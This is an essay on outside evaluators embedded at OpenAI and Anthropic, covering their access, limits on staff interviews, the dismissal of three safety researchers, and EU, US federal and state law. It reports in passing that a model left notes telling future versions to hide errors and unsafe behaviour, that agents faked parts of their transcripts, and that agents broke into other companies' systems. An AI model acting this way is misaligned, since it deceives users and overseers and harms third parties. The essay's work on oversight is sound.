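In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has the largest known team, with six people who will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them or their successors.

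Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that subversion would be visible in their reasoning. The first claim is about the training process, and Apollo's access is unusually well suited to testing it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the relevant code, datasets and records of RL runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI also promised records of how staff intervened in training. This access covers all three tiers of Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments, but only for the models, claims and periods that OpenAI and Apollo agree on.

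Such access could help evaluators investigate faults like one OpenAI has already reported. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave notes telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could look for the checkpoint where such a habit began and check whether the model's rewards went up when it left the notes, which an evaluator with only the released model could not do.

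The other three assessments are narrower. METR, which had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the review and will report what OpenAI granted or refused, which is useful because refusals can help readers see where the evidence is limited. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.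 Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so this rule could keep the public from learning about the models that most need scrutiny. The full findings, including any that cannot be published, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,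 the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The critics are right about the promise, but access to Slack is not always more useful than access to rewards. For a question Apollo has already agreed to ask, such as whether training rewarded subversion, the training records are better evidence than Slack. Slack is more useful for finding problems nobody has thought to ask about. For example, before the GPT-4o update, an evaluator who could read Slack might have found the staff channel about sycophancy and known what to test.

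### How much assurance these arrangements give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for outside audits, sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditor relies heavily on material from the company, so can conclude little more than that the company's claims are consistent with it. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more, including how the organisation works, and can confirm more of the claims independently. At AAL-3 the auditor has deep and lasting enough access to expect to discover a serious misstatement. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

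OpenAI's summer pilot was at AAL-1 by these definitions. The researchers read internal code, which is deep access for that level, but they had only three weeks, looked at one system and could not confirm the repairs. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models and lets METR learn from staff who were not preselected. These placements are judgements, and METR's could change once it reports what Anthropic let it do in practice.

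To reach AAL-3, METR would need a way to verify that the records are complete. The Hugging Face investigators partly did this by matching a random sample of messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. To extend such checks to training, METR could, for example, choose RL episodes at random from the company's storage rather than receive a selection.

Neither arrangement comes near AAL-4. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and control the computers that hold the evidence, so either company could probably hide a dataset if it wanted to. An honest company might also unknowingly pass on false records, since some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own transcripts.

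### What staff can tell an evaluator

Employees often know things that aren't written down, such as which reward the team never trusted or why it stopped a run. They can also tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. OpenAI's terms limit this in two ways.

The first limit is on whom the assessors may talk to. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is not on the list therefore could not discuss a complaint about the company with Apollo without OpenAI knowing beforehand.

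Who Apollo interviews matters more than how many people it interviews. If the list of interviewees leaves out the team responsible for a fault, Apollo may never hear of the fault. This can happen without bad faith, because managers tend to nominate the people who know the official account best.

The second limit is that Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. If an engineer says that a grader had access to the model's reasoning for two weeks in June, Apollo can check the grader's inputs for June and publish what it finds. But if those inputs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

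### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an employee on the list may hesitate to speak. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

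The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Balesni later recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening at all.

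If OpenAI's account is right, employees can talk to evaluators safely as long as they follow the rules on confidential information, and the remedy would be to make those rules clearer, for example with a list of approved contacts. If the researchers' account is right, an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can lose that job over how a conversation went, and written rules would help only if they also protected staff who spoke in good faith.

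Other employees cannot know which account is true, so the dismissals may make them cautious either way. Suppose five people know of a fault and each independently has a 60% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that none of them does is about 1%. If fear for their jobs lowers the 60% to 20%, the chance of hearing nothing rises to 33%. An evaluator should therefore not be much reassured by a lack of complaints at a company where staff fear for their jobs. A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

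### Leaks and the need for context

Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that they feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. They have reason to worry, because METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. An evaluator who learned how OpenAI designs its rewards could accidentally give a useful hint to a colleague at Anthropic.

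Evaluators often need information that companies keep secret for commercial reasons. Redwood, for example, could not fully judge how much it mattered that OpenAI's graders had seen some models' reasoning, because the total amount of RL was a commercial secret. An embedded evaluator could learn the total, work out whether the exposure was large compared with published experiments, and publish the conclusion without the number. Anthropic says it admits evaluators for this reason, because it considers information about computing power and training too sensitive to publish.

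Rules about what information an evaluator may take out of the company harm an evaluation less than rules about what the evaluator may see inside. Company-owned devices and narrow redactions protect secrets while leaving the evaluator free to follow the evidence. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the risk that an evaluator will take secrets to a rival. Its list of approved employees adds little further protection, because Apollo will already have seen training data and rewards, which a competitor would value far more than most office conversations.

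The case for restricting access to Slack is stronger, because full access would expose business plans and personal matters unrelated to the assessment. A company could instead let an evaluator search only the channels of the teams that build training tasks and graders.

### European law

On paper, the European Union's AI Act reaches further into development than any voluntary arrangement. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of training and testing, including information about the training data, and give it to the European Commission on request. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The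 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

A regulator with these powers could investigate a faulty grader against the company's wishes. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exempts the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems. The argument is strongest for a model that the company never releases, since the documentation for a released model has to cover its earlier training.

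Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those investigations may test the point.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act is less demanding about outside evaluators. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. The details it does give are mostly about access to the model itself, including versions with few safeguards and their chains of thought. A company could probably satisfy the code without showing an outside evaluator any training data or graders.

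### The White House Accord

The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

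The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may lack the expertise the standards require, or may start work on terms too narrow to meet them.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls and presents the November agreements as part of meeting that commitment. Controls are part of how a company works, so the Accord covers more than the finished model, but whether it covers training is still open. A standard could require a company to check what its graders receive, in which case an auditor would have to examine the graders. If the standard covers only security and agent monitoring, an auditor could approve a company's controls without learning anything about its rewards.

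### State law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report the results of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. None of these duties requires a company to hire an outside auditor or give one access to its training records. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties to publish and to report incidents.

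The California law can still affect claims about the development process, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A developer that knowingly lied about its training to make a model look safer could break the law even if no test of the model would expose the lie. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. This exception would probably cover Anthropic's first answer to METR about the training of Claude Opus 4.

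The law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger, provided they report it to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR would have less protection under this law than one who took it to the attorney general.

California can get internal records through the courts. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, including people the company would not have listed for evaluators. But the process is slow, and much of what it uncovers may stay sealed.
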